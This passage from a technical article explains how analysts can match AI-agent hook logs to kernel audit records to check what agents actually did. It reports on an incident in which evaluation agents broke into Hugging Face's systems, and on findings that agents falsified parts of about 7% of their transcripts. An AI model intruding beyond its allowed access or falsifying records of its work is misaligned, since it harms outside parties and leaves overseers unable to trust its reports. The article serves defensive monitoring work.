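Elastic's sample log entry contains the session, machine, user, time and command, but no process ID. An administrator can add one. If the hook is a shell script, for example, it can write its own process ID, `$$`, to the log. Because the agent program starts the hook, the analyst can then find the script's start event in the kernel's record and follow its parent processes to the agent program.

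Suppose that the agent on web-03 runs the deployment script and has a hook of this kind. The joined records might look like this:

| Time | Record | Process | Parent | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:23:40 | Hook | 4204 | – | Session 7c1e is about to run `./deploy.sh` |
| 10:23:40 | Kernel | 4204 | 3960 | The hook script started |
| 10:23:40 | Kernel | 4205 | 3960 | A shell started and ran `./deploy.sh` |
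| 10:23:41 | Kernel | 4206 | 4205 | `chmod` changed the permissions of config.yaml |
| 10:23:44 | Hook | 4211 | – | Session 7c1e finished `./deploy.sh` |

The hook script and the shell have the same parent, process 3960, which is the agent program. The shell started between the two hook entries and ran the command recorded in both. The analyst can therefore attribute the permission change to session 7c1e, although `chmod` does not appear in the hook log.

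To get the kernel's side, she can search by time, as codeshrew suggests doing after each agent session:

```
ausearch -ts 10:23:40 -te 10:23:44 -ui 991 -i
```

This command uses the server's local time, whereas Elastic's hook entries are in UTC.

Time alone is not a reliable way to match an agent's log entries to kernel records. Elastic's entries are accurate only to the second, and the agent in Sysdig's captured session ran a command every two seconds on average. One agent program can also run several sessions or sub-agents at once, so their commands overlap and the analyst has to compare the text of the commands as well. To find work that continues in the background after the second hook entry, the analyst has to search by process ancestry.

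Several companies sell products that join these records automatically. Help Net Security's *SentinelOne brings runtime threat detection and response to AI agents* describes a single graph connecting the user's request to the resulting process or file. Neither that article nor Sysdig's announcement reports how often the product it covers links an event to the right request.

### When the records disagree

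Loris Degioanni, Sysdig's founder and chief technology officer, argues that when an agent's report and its actions disagree, "you have a detection". But if the kernel really sees seven processes for each logged action, most processes will have no log entry of their own, and an alert for each one would be useless. The comparison only makes sense after the analyst has assigned child processes to the tool calls that started them. Even then, a mismatch can have ordinary causes:

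| Mismatch | Possible explanations |
|---|---|
| The kernel recorded a file access that fits no logged action | The hooks weren't loaded or didn't cover that tool; the developer did it under the same account; background work continued after the call; the agent program left the action out |
| The agent logged an action that the kernel didn't record | The user or a rule refused the call; the tool ran on another machine; no audit rule covered the file; the event was lost; the log entry is false |
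| The two records show different commands | The shell expanded an abbreviation; the analyst matched the wrong process; someone or something changed the log |

A mismatch therefore warrants investigation but does not prove that an agent misreported its work. The analyst can rule out some explanations by checking the `lost` counter, the audit rules in force and whether the hooks were sending other events at the time.

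The comparison is more useful when a call was refused. If Prempti denied a request to read credentials.env, and a minute later the kernel recorded that a process descended from the agent opened the file, this would prove that the refusal didn't keep the agent's processes from opening it. It wouldn't show that the model was trying to get around the rule, because a deployment script may open the file every time it runs.

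### Records used in the Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators had to reconstruct what many agents had done, so their work tested which records are available after a serious incident.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, lists two main sources. They are over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted to each other, and about 1,300 transcripts, each with the actions and reasoning from one agent run. OpenAI gave METR this material. METR warns that the data missed a small fraction of the relevant activity. The timestamps in its graphs are reconstructions and may contain small errors.

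METR also found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. This is direct evidence that an agent's own record can be wrong about what the agent did. A record of program starts, stored where the agents couldn't change it, would have provided an independent check. The agents in this evaluation believed that a scorer would read their transcripts, so the 7% figure doesn't indicate how often agents falsify logs in ordinary work.

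In its account of the intrusion and its initial response, OpenAI mentions alerts from its monitoring tools, preserved storage, and files saved from an outside account that the agents had used. It also matched its findings with those of Hugging Face. According to Elastic Security Labs' *Hugging Face breach*, Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions on its own side.

Neither METR's list of main sources nor OpenAI's account of the intrusion and initial response mentions kernel audit records. It is unclear whether investigators had file events from the machines where the agents ran, or whether they compared any with the transcripts.
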